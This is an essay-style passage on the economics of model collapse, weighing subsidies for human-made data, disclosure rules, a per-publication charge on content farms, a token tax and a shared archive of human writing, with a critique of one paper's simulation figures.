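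*The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) studies a subsidy for data of proven human origin. In its simulation, the subsidy cuts the synthetic share of training data from 41% to 22%. Compulsory disclosure cuts it to 28%, achieves about three quarters of the subsidy's welfare gain and costs less to run. A cap on royalties and a general payment to data producers do much less.

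The ranking is plausible, but the sizes are unreliable. The paper uses its own retraining experiment to estimate how fast quality falls, and published figures from four other studies give nearly the same rate. At that rate, the subsidy should raise model quality by about 24% after ten generations, but the simulation shows a 1.1% fall. The formula for the ideal subsidy also gives a smaller payment when model collapse is more costly, the reverse of what one would expect. The paper's most useful result is a proof that if only producers know where their data came from, no payment scheme based on what they reveal can achieve the ideal outcome in every case.

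A charge on publication avoids this problem because everyone can pay it. A one-cent charge is negligible for a journalist who spends a day on an article, but it doubles the cost of an article that a content farm generates for one cent. In the earlier examples, the charge would cut daily output from 1,000 articles to 500 at the farm whose earnings tail off slowly, but only from 990 to 980 at the farm whose readers run out. If generation became ten times cheaper, the charge would remove about 91% of the first farm's articles, compared with 70% for denying copyright.

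*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) concludes that a charge on AI generation should rise as AI content saturates a market and as people find it harder to tell good work from synthetic noise. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses another version, a "token tax" on the AI text that companies sell, proposed by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. That tax would also fall on private summaries and code that never reach the web, and people who run free models on their own computers would escape it. Marketplaces and advertising networks are better placed to collect a charge on publication, since producers already have accounts with them. The charge would be much harder to collect from websites without advertising.

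A shared archive would spare developers from each searching the same web for human writing. The largest companies already hold text from before ChatGPT, so newcomers and universities would gain most from a common copy. The archive would need new human writing every year to stay useful, though perhaps not much, since a few new real measurements each round preserved most of the variance in the heights example.

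Unsplash's release was in effect a small shared archive of human photographs, and it made its contributors upload less. An archive that takes work without permission could therefore reduce the supply it is meant to preserve. The same contributors were three times as likely as others to join Unsplash's paid programme, which forbids AI training. They may have wanted the money, the ban or both, so an archive would probably have to offer payment and a way to refuse.
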